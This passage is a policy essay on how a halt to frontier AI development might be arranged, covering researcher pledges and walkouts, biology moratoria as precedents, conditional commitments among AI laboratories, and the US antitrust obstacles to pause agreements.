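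They would also have to act against the United States, which did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. The United States is already organising the same supply chain through Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of chips and other inputs to AI. The initiative has 24 signatories, according to The Daily Jagran's *India Joins US-Led Global Push To Protect AI Supply Chains*, and the Netherlands, Japan and the United Kingdom are all taking part. The states with the most control over chips are thus already used to acting together, but they do so to protect their own access to AI and limit China's.

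Several signatories are also trying to speed up AI development. Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere in the weeks around the signing. On 3 December Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, launched a plan to accelerate European AI, and Macron said Europeans had "no other choice". Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that, under the plan, ASML and Mistral will build computing capacity in Europe for cutting-edge models.

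## What researchers and professional bodies can stop

Companies and governments both need people who know how to train a frontier model, and those people could refuse. A profession can stop something in two ways. Its members can withdraw their labour, which works if they are hard to replace. Its institutions can damage the standing of anyone who goes ahead by denying them publication, grants, a licence or the respect of colleagues.

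American doctors have used both refusal and the threat of professional sanctions against executions. In February 2006 California called off the execution of Michael Morales after two anaesthesiologists refused to take part. In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology warned that it could withdraw certification from any anaesthesiologist who helped with a lethal injection, and few hospitals will employ one who has lost it. Other states continued executions with other staff.

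AI has almost nothing like that certificate, because nobody needs a licence to train a model. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013 but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society, can expel members who break its code of ethics, but they can keep working in the field. Journals also have little influence, since frontier developers keep their best methods secret and announce models on their own websites. Developers get their money from investors and customers, whereas biologists often get theirs from panels of other biologists. A professional society that ordered its members to stop might also break antitrust law, under which the Supreme Court ruled against a society of American engineers in 1978. The remaining sources of pressure are researchers' ability to withhold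 their labour and whatever value companies place on their reputation when competing for staff.

### Four moratoria in biology

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a slowdown in which researchers agree that certain systems are too dangerous to develop until someone shows otherwise. Biologists have made similar agreements about their own research several times.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. Any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory could have continued this work. Berg later said that scientists around the world observed the pause,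 which lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for more dangerous experiments.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made guidelines similar to Asilomar's a condition of its grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval. The guidelines didn't bind private companies, but hardly any were involved in the research when the pause began. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with keeping research from getting ahead of safety, and adds that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

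Flu researchers stopped at a later stage in 2012, after Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had already altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. That January, 39 researchers, including both men, announced a 60-day pause in such work, which they extended to a year. Only high-containment laboratories could have continued, and none is known to have done so. NIH had funded both teams, so openly defying the pause would have put their funding at risk.

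The pause allowed time to write rules but didn't keep the results secret. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the details, then reversed itself in March 2012, by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's case, and both papers appeared in full within months. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over, except in countries, including the United States, where the government had not yet settled its conditions for the research. The American government stopped funding experiments of this type from October 2014 to December 2017, more than three times as long as the researchers' voluntary pause.

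The norm against heritable gene editing had weaker backing. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington, convened by the American, British and Chinese academies, said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Many fertility clinics could have done so anyway with help from a molecular biologist. In November 2018 He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but did not stop him.

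He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. By then a third gene-edited child had been born. Nearly universal condemnation probably discouraged imitators, but it came after the first births. The norm against gene-edited births keeps most of its value after one breach because the breach affects only a few children, whereas a breach by a leading developer would end an AI halt.

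The latest case concerns mirror-image bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from molecules that are the reverse of those in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked colleagues not to build such organisms and funders not to pay for them. Some of the 38 had been working towards a mirror cell themselves, and one, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her project. The norm has held so far, but no one can yet build a living mirror bacterium, which the group thought was at least a decade away. Researchers can give up something that distant far more easily than a product due next year.

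AI researchers are in a worse position to stop work in their field than any of these biologists, except perhaps those who faced He Jiankui. The signers of the 1974 and 2012 letters largely ran the laboratories that could do the work, and public funders could punish the rest. If a frontier AI researcher refuses to do the work, the company can assign it to a colleague.

### A pledge that takes effect only if others sign

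A proposal posted in May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, tries to get around this problem by following the model of the mirror-life moratorium. Its author supposes that many researchers keep doing work that worries them because they can't change anything alone.

The plan starts with surveying researchers on what they would do and what prevents them from doing it. Earlier surveys covered what they believe about the risks. If enough people were willing, organisers would collect signatures on a conditional pledge. Each signatory would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier laboratory signed too. The proposal leaves both numbers open and lists seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceXAI), Alibaba and DeepSeek.

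Signatories would give their real names and prove where they work, but the organisers would keep the names secret unless every laboratory reached the threshold. Until then, the website would show only a running count for each laboratory, under labels such as "Org. A" and "Org. B", so that people could see when the walkout was close. Walking out could mean taking a holiday or unpaid leave, leaving against company policy, or turning up but refusing to do anything except safety work.

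The author expects the pledge to be useful even if the walkout never happens, because a high count would show that researchers were willing to make sacrifices, and a low one would show that the industry can't regulate itself. The second claim is doubtful, since opponents of a halt would say that a low count showed researchers weren't very worried.

Laboratory staff have made one mass threat that worked, but they were not motivated by caution about AI. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. They had advantages that the pledge's signatories would lack. Microsoft had offered them jobs, only one company was involved, and the crisis had put in doubt a sale in which many of them were about to sell their shares at a high price.

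### Where the pledge could fail

A low threshold is achievable but stops little, because 100 people would be less than 2% of Anthropic's staff and about 1% of OpenAI's. A high threshold lets the least worried laboratory block everyone. A percentage of the research staff would be fairer than a fixed number, but the organisers would need to know how many researchers each company has.

The amount of time a walkout gains also depends on how much the work still needs people. Suppose that a share f of a developer's researchers leave for K months, and that its speed depends on the number of researchers raised to a power a. Then

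$$\text{delay}=K\times\left(1-(1-f)^{a}\right)$$

If a is 1, halving the staff halves the speed, and if a is 0, the number of staff doesn't affect the speed. The table shows the delay from a six-month walkout for two illustrative values of a.

| Share who walk out | Delay if a = 0.5 | Delay if a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 days | 1.5 days |
| 20% | 19 days | 8 days |
| 50% | 53 days | 24 days |
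| 90% | 125 days | 67 days |

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, which they aren't. Losing the few people who know how to keep a very large training run stable could do far more damage than the table indicates. The damage could also be smaller, because managers would move the remaining staff to the most important projects, and a run already under way needs few people.

As AI does more of the work, a developer moves from the middle column towards the right-hand one. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's merged code, and a pledge by researchers would not withdraw that labour. A commenter on the proposal suggested that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers, and the author agreed that researchers' chance to have a major impact "may be closing". The pledge has the most force now, but many researchers still think a halt is premature. It would have the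 least force once AI systems were building their own successors.

Staff at the Chinese laboratories may face government scrutiny and punishments beyond losing a job, so a threshold that includes Alibaba and DeepSeek may never be met. A version without them might still be worthwhile for a short walkout. Moonshot, which the list omits, could catch up in about three months, so there is little reason to set K much higher than three in an American-only pledge.

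Employers could retaliate against a walkout. A worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job has 60 days to find a new sponsor, so a three-month walkout could end with that person leaving the country. According to one count cited in the proposal, about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, though some are now citizens or permanent residents. American law lets a company permanently replace workers who strike over pay and conditions, and it may not protect a strike over whether the product should exist. Supervisors, including many of the senior researchers who are hardest to replace, have even fewer rights.

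Staying and doing only safety work would reduce these risks, and a sympathetic manager might allow it. But much safety work also makes models more useful, so a company could formally accept the walkout and lose little.

Secrecy is hard to guarantee too. Checking that someone works at a laboratory usually requires messaging their work address, which the employer can read, and the author concedes that no method is free of risk. Encryption could keep the names secret until the threshold was met. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, similarly holds reports back until more than one person names the same offender. Encryption can't ensure that signatories are sincere, however. A company could have N loyal employees sign, wait for its rivals' researchers to walk out, and keep its own working. Once the names were public, signatories who stayed at work would risk only embarrassment.

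### Four per cent of staff signed a statement

The best available measure of support inside the companies is *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement asking for the ability to slow AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces Andrew Trask's calculation of the share of each company's staff who had signed by 28 July, based on LinkedIn staff counts.

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
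|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

These shares understate support among researchers, because the staff figures also include salespeople, lawyers and other non-researchers. The shares would be five times as high, about 21% overall and 49% at Anthropic, under the generous assumptions that a fifth of the staff did research and every signatory was a researcher. Support was also stronger among senior leaders. The signatories include OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and four of Anthropic's co-founders besides Amodei.

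Most of the signatories have not promised anything like a work stoppage. They requested only preparations, and signing involved little risk for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies endorsed the statement. An OpenAI employee posting as viemccoy signed it while saying "I'm not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. The signatures of senior staff are also ambiguous evidence that they would stop work. A chief scientist who wants a pause can argue for one when the company's leaders meet to decide, and a walkout would be aimed partly at those leaders.

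If every signatory had nevertheless signed the conditional pledge, with N set at 200, Anthropic and OpenAI would have passed easily and Google would have missed by one. The walkout would have failed anyway, since thezvi found SpaceXAI conspicuously missing, and staff at Alibaba or DeepSeek had little reason to sign a request to the US government.

### One resignation in September

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He had specialised in pretraining at OpenAI, and Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that a friend had once tried to persuade him to give up that work as too dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic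 after four months, two months before any of his shares there would vest, although he still had equity in OpenAI.

Losing his shares made him more believable than someone who leaves rich. He wasn't exposing misconduct, and he rejects the word "whistleblower". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected the pressure to race would make it cut corners. The post got more than 115 million views in about a day. Most earlier resignations of this kind had been directed at OpenAI (Fortune, 2026), so a resignation from the laboratory with the most cautious reputation was newsworthy.

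Over the next four days, staff at several companies urged their executives to pause development, according to the Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which is based on interviews with a dozen employees. Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Amodei published his essay on pacing, and WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman delayed OpenAI's stock-market listing until 2027, citing safety. Members of Congress from both parties also called for investigations.

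Coxon probably affected the timing of these events more than their direction. Axios reported that two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. Staff had been alarmed since the breach at Hugging Face, and one Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's comments that "it's what we've all been saying". AI safety organisations also helped Coxon by spreading his posts quickly, which critics took as proof of a coordinated campaign for regulation.

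His departure affected Anthropic through its reputation, by making a private opinion public and making it safer for colleagues to repeat. It can't have noticeably slowed the company's research. Resigning gives researchers real power, but each can use it only once, and it weakens with repetition because a tenth resignation is less surprising than the first. Joe Benton, who had been on the British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad with Coxon, left Anthropic's safety staff for METR in late August with a similar warning and drew far less attention.

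### Refusing from inside the company

Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that same week. The group was formed to help employees hold companies to their safety commitments, and it encourages them to consider, in Mishkin's words, "how to use your leverage in staying".

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

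That reversal helped start a union drive at Google DeepMind in London. Workers launched it in May 2026, after a new deal between Google and the Pentagon, and threatened "research strikes" on core products such as Gemini (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The Communication Workers Union's statement, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, lists an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds among the workers' demands. The company declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks.

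Those talks did not satisfy the staff. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and a second union, Unite, asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents. By 1 December, Steinhorn expected a vote soon on a union that would represent about 1,200 people (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

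The organisers are mainly worried about military use and surveillance, and they aren't demanding a halt to frontier development. A right to refuse projects could still be useful in a halt, since staff could decline to work on the next model without resigning. They would have to win that right first, and British law obliges an employer to bargain with a union recognised in this way only over pay, hours and holidays. Even if they won it and all 1,200 refused to work on the next Gemini, they would slow Google while OpenAI and Anthropic carried on.

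## Turning conditional promises into a joint commitment

When staff slow one laboratory, its rivals benefit unless they slow down too. A company can avoid this by promising to stop only if its rivals also stop. Anthropic made the best-known offer of this kind in June 2026, when it wrote that it would expect to slow or temporarily stop its work if "other developers at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, covered the news under a headline in which the company "urges a global pause". The headline overstates Anthropic's position, because the company asked only for the option of a pause and described what it expected to do without committing to it.

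The offer also depends on verification systems that nobody has built. They would have to let each developer confirm that the others had stopped, anywhere in the world, and keep a cheat from secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. Anthropic's research institute has promised to help build them. The company cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors checked that missiles were destroyed, as evidence that such systems are possible, but notes that similar arrangements took decades to develop.

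Anthropic also wants several laboratories in more than one country to stop on the same terms, after agreeing on what triggers the halt, what ends it and who judges disputes. It did not say whether "other developers" means all of them or only a sufficient number, and most of what follows depends on which it meant.

### What other laboratory heads have offered

Hassabis has said most directly what he would do if everyone stopped. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every company and country would join, and he said he thought so. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in September he linked Amodei's essay to his own July proposal for an industry-wide body that would test frontier models before release.

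Altman has offered to slow down alongside rivals, and since November he has wanted shared limits on capability. But he and Nvidia's Huang told a conference on 15 September that AI companies would pace themselves safely without regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*.

Musk wants competitors to review one another's models before release, which would not restrict training. He also signed the 2023 letter asking every laboratory to pause and incorporated a new AI company the same month, which shows how little a signature can commit someone to. Nadella backed efforts to develop mechanisms "to make this more than just talk", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

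None of these statements names the rivals that would have to stop, or how many, or for how long.

### A promise that may never fall due

Anthropic could keep its June promise without ever halting development. If the promise requires every developer near the frontier to join, a single refusal releases Anthropic from it, and among half a dozen companies in two rival countries, at least one will probably refuse. A company that expects this can get credit for caution without expecting to stop. Amodei wrote in his second essay that pausing AI development is infeasible, which strengthens the suspicion that Anthropic is doing this. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he also argued that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. He meant this as a reason to legislate, but it also applies to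 Anthropic's own promise.

The reply is that the promise makes refusing harder to justify. A developer that carries on today is doing what every other developer does. If four laboratories had publicly promised to stop as soon as the fifth agreed, the fifth's refusal would be the only reason all five were still working, and its staff, customers and government would know it.

Promises can also change what rivals expect of each other. John Schulman signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because he thought it "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In a stag hunt, a hunter who wants the stag may still go after a hare because he doesn't know the others want the stag too.

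This reply works much better if the promise is precise, with a list of names and a number that anyone can check, because nobody can say when "other developers" have stopped. A company can also show its sincerity by working to make its own condition achievable. Anthropic has done some of this by admitting embedded evaluators, who could confirm that Anthropic is keeping its side of a bargain before Anthropic can confirm that others are keeping theirs.

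### Five laboratories with different conditions

Suppose there are five laboratories, A to E. A and B will each stop if at least one other laboratory stops, C if at least two others do, D if at least three others do, and E only if all four others do. If each waits for others to stop first, all five carry on. But if they all stop at the same moment, every condition is met, including E's, and none of them has a reason to restart.

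One can find the largest group that can stop by starting with every laboratory that hasn't refused outright, removing any whose condition the rest cannot meet, and repeating until no more drop out.

| Who refuses outright | Who drops out as a result | Who can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | A, B, C, D, E |
| E | Nobody | A, B, C, D |
| D | E | A, B, C |
| C | D, E | A, B |
| B | A, C, D, E | Nobody |

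If E refuses, the other four can still stop, because each requires at most three others to stop. If B refuses, none of them can. The halt in this example therefore depends on A and B, which require the fewest others to stop, rather than on E, which requires the most. An organiser should secure the willing laboratories before spending months on the reluctant one. If every laboratory required all four others to stop, a single refusal would prevent all of them from stopping.

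The five also don't all have to stop at once. If A and B stop on the same day, C joins them because two laboratories have already stopped, D follows C, and E follows D. If A were willing to stop alone, it could start the whole sequence. OpenAI did act alone when it stopped training its most capable models in September, but no rival had promised to follow.

Such chains break easily. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic example in 1978. In a crowd of 100, one person will riot alone, a second will join after seeing one rioter, a third after seeing two, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the second person needs to see two rioters instead of one, the riot never grows past one rioter.

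If laboratory A promises to stop once B has stopped, and B promises to stop once A has stopped, both will wait forever. Each promise has to take effect when the other laboratory is bound by a matching promise, before either has stopped. The simplest way to arrange this is for each laboratory to deposit a signed commitment with a neutral party, which finds the largest group of laboratories whose conditions can all be met together and gives everyone in that group the same stopping date. Some crowdfunding sites similarly charge backers only if total pledges reach a target.

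Laboratories aren't interchangeable, so in practice the conditions in these promises would have to name companies, or at least specify how close to the frontier a company must be to count.

### Unanimity or a lower threshold

Suppose a halt by all five laboratories would delay the next increment by 12 months, while a halt by any four would delay it by only two months, because the fifth would catch up. Suppose also that each laboratory has an independent 80% chance of signing.

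The halt takes effect 33% of the time with a unanimity clause and 74% of the time if four signatures are enough. The average delay rises from 3.9 months with unanimity to 4.8 months with four signatures.

The lower threshold therefore looks better, but it also gives each laboratory a new reason to refuse. Under unanimity, a refusal leaves the race as it was, but if four signatures are enough, a laboratory that refuses may get to carry on while its four competitors wait, which is the outcome it would like best. If this temptation lowers each laboratory's chance of signing from 80% to 76%, the average delay falls to 3.8 months, slightly worse than unanimity at 80%. At 70%, it is 2.7 months. The choice therefore depends on how much the easier terms would tempt developers to stay out, which nobody has measured. With a lower threshold, four companies will also sometimes make the full sacrifice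 of stopping and gain only two months of delay.

The parties could get some of the benefit of both rules by making the length of the halt depend on who joins. They might stop for one month if four sign and for a year if all five do. The fifth laboratory could then gain a month at most by refusing, and the four would have that month to put pressure on it. An expiry date would also help, because a company is more likely to sign a promise that can't take effect three years later in circumstances it can't foresee.

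### From announcements to contracts

The loosest form of commitment is a set of parallel announcements, in which each company states what it will do and owes the others nothing. The heads of four laboratories endorsed pacing this way within hours on 12 September. They needed no lawyers or negotiations, but any of them could change his mind the next day.

Companies can make such promises at the same time and in the same words without becoming any more bound by them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all five American frontier developers and China's Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below certain thresholds. But each company set the thresholds in its own safety framework, which it could later rewrite.

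The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI) has the same weakness, even though the companies signed a single document. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for oversight. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements and contains no pause. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single way of testing. A laboratory whose promise depended on its rivals' conduct therefore couldn't use the accord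 to check that conduct. The regular meetings may be the most useful part, because they bring all five American frontier developers together.

Laboratories can bind themselves more tightly by each signing a contract with the same auditor, as Alaga and Schuett proposed. Besides ordering the pauses, the auditor could hold the conditional commitments and announce when they satisfy one another's conditions, so that no laboratory would have to show its conditions to a competitor. But a laboratory that broke its contract would be breaking a promise to the auditor, who loses little when somebody trains a model. The contract would therefore need a stated penalty, preferably a large deposit that the laboratory forfeits if it cheats.

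A formal agreement among all the laboratories would give each a legal claim against a defector. It could set the trigger, the length of the halt and the penalties, and name an arbitrator. But American courts won't order a company to do something that would itself break antitrust law. If a judge found the agreement illegal, the defector could keep its new model and pay nothing, while the companies that kept their word might face lawsuits for signing.

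The parties can also build trust through small steps taken in turn. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either, and by August the Americans, British and Soviets had signed a treaty banning such tests. Small steps limit what a laboratory loses if a rival cheats. If it renews the halt every two weeks after a check, it loses about two weeks, rather than the six months it would lose if it committed to six months at once and discovered only at the end that a rival had kept working.

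A known end date can undermine the halt. Suppose each two-week step is worth 1 to every laboratory if all of them observe it, secretly working through a step is worth an extra 3, and the others resume work as soon as they find out. A laboratory then gains by cheating only when fewer than three further steps remain. If everyone knows the end date, no laboratory can trust the others to observe the last few steps. Each then has a reason to cheat just before the others do, which can push cheating earlier and earlier until the halt collapses. The parties can avoid a known last step by tying the end of the halt to a condition, such as passing a safety test.

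Something like this exchange has begun. Altman matched Amodei's offer of embedded evaluators the same day, and Anthropic published its loss figures within two weeks of OpenAI's. Neither step slowed anyone down. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run is a greater sacrifice, and no rival has publicly matched it.

### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover almost any contract, so the courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a laboratory that decides to stop entirely on its own doesn't violate it.

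*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that if laboratories agree to pause, a court could see this as an output restriction, meaning an agreement between competitors to limit how much they produce, how good it is or how fast they produce it. Output restrictions, along with price fixing, are among the clearest cases of what the Act was written to prevent.

The classification matters because courts judge restraints in two ways. Under the rule of reason, they weigh a restraint's benefits to competition against its harm. Other restraints are illegal per se, which means that the agreement alone is enough to condemn the parties and the court doesn't hear their justification. A "naked" output restriction, which has no purpose beyond limiting production, is illegal per se, and Holland & Knight doubt that any safety argument would save an agreement that a court had classified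 this way. They add that wording matters, because a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise is easier to defend, but it doesn't commit the companies to a halt.

Even under the rule of reason, a court may not accept safety as a justification for restricting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided that competition produces better results. An industry could not escape that decision by arguing that competition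 was dangerous in its own case, which is almost exactly what advocates of a pause argue about AI.

The comparison has limits. The engineers banned all bidding, even on projects that weren't dangerous, whereas laboratories could limit a pause to cases where a model has failed a test. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds that the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from these companies. He thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause for those reasons. But a company's lawyer also has to consider that losing a private antitrust case means paying triple damages, that state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government doesn't, and that the litigation can last years.

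Felstead also compares the forms of commitment. Voluntary pausing by each laboratory raises little concern, a shared auditor is more defensible than a direct agreement, and a formal agreement risks per se treatment. He thinks the main difficulty is that the features that make a pause likely to hold also make it easier to attack in court. A pause works if the parties commit themselves, notify each other of failures, check compliance and punish defectors, but each of these features also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

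Conditional promises are a particular problem under antitrust law. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld an order against the retailer Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers one at a time to hold products back from discount warehouse clubs. Each maker was willing only if its competitors did the same, and the court took this as evidence that the makers had in effect agreed with one another. A court could draw the same inference about five laboratories with separate contracts and one auditor.

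A company can face legal action even for an offer that no one accepts. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, because its chief executive had used a public call with investors to explain how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. Anthropic's June statement is much vaguer and isn't about prices, so a similar case seems unlikely. But adding the numbers and names that would make a conditional promise useful would also make it look more like the Valassis call.

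Existing exceptions help only partly. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages for ventures that notify the government. It would cover laboratories that did safety research together, but it generally doesn't protect a promise to stop other research, which a halt would require. Informal support from the White House would not be enough either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court answered that such approval gives no immunity unless Congress has provided for it.

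### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the four companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow down, and so gave customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also trace the coordination back to the employees' statement in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

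The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety, so the plaintiffs aren't defending fast progress. They don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This argument closely follows the reasoning of *Professional Engineers*.

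The subscribers' case has weaknesses. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to set out facts suggesting that companies actually agreed, not just that they acted alike. Altman's promise on 12 September was to copy Amodei's plan for evaluators, and none of the four companies' leaders named a rate of progress. The July statement asked the government for help, and antitrust law generally protects competitors who petition the government together. The subscribers would also have to show what they lost, even though the companies kept releasing better models through the autumn.

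The plaintiffs can use a defendant's own account of when the talks began. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, which means the talks began before the essay. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays Bloomberg's report that the talks seemed to be more about cooperating on safety than agreeing to slow down. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs will presumably ask for records of the talks.

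The only ruling reported by early December is procedural. SpaceXAI wanted to split off from the case and take the claims against it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate from the suit (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court has not yet decided whether the September statements amounted to an agreement.

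### Waiver, guidance or neither

Amodei anticipated the legal problem and, in his September essay, asked the government to mediate between the laboratories or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered the next day that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation, and Lehane said the same about the talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

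Altman and Amodei disagree less than it seems. Altman was talking about work such as comparing monitoring methods or warning other laboratories about dangerous behaviour, which laboratories can probably do without much legal risk. Amodei also wants common limits on the rate of progress, which look much more like an output restriction. Altman has wanted common limits too since 30 November, so OpenAI's view that it needs no waiver may not apply to its latest proposal.

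Congress has shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust waiver. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give one to the most powerful companies in history. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that regulators and some smaller technology companies also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

Commentators on the left and right share the suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would burden newcomers and protect established companies like his own. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. The criticism matters even if Amodei is sincere, because a joint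 halt would freeze the ranking of developers with Anthropic at or near the top. A waiver limited to halting work, with no discussion of prices or customers, would reduce the risk of a cartel but wouldn't remove Anthropic's advantage.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. Asianet Newsable reports that the proposal has gone into the annual defence bill. It would protect a laboratory that told its rivals about a failed test, but apparently not an agreement among them all to stop as a result.

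Regulators could also issue guidance without granting an exemption. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI laboratories, but he would like the Justice Department and the FTC to say when they would judge a pausing arrangement under the rule of reason. The two agencies have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors. They issued similar guidance in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

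Laboratories could learn from guidance whether federal officials were likely to prosecute them, but guidance doesn't bind judges, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The four subscribers could have filed their suit even if the FTC had approved all of the companies' statements. Only Congress can rule out such suits. It could exempt the agreement, or it could order the halt itself, since companies aren't conspiring when they obey a law.

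## Checking that developers have stopped, and how long a halt can last

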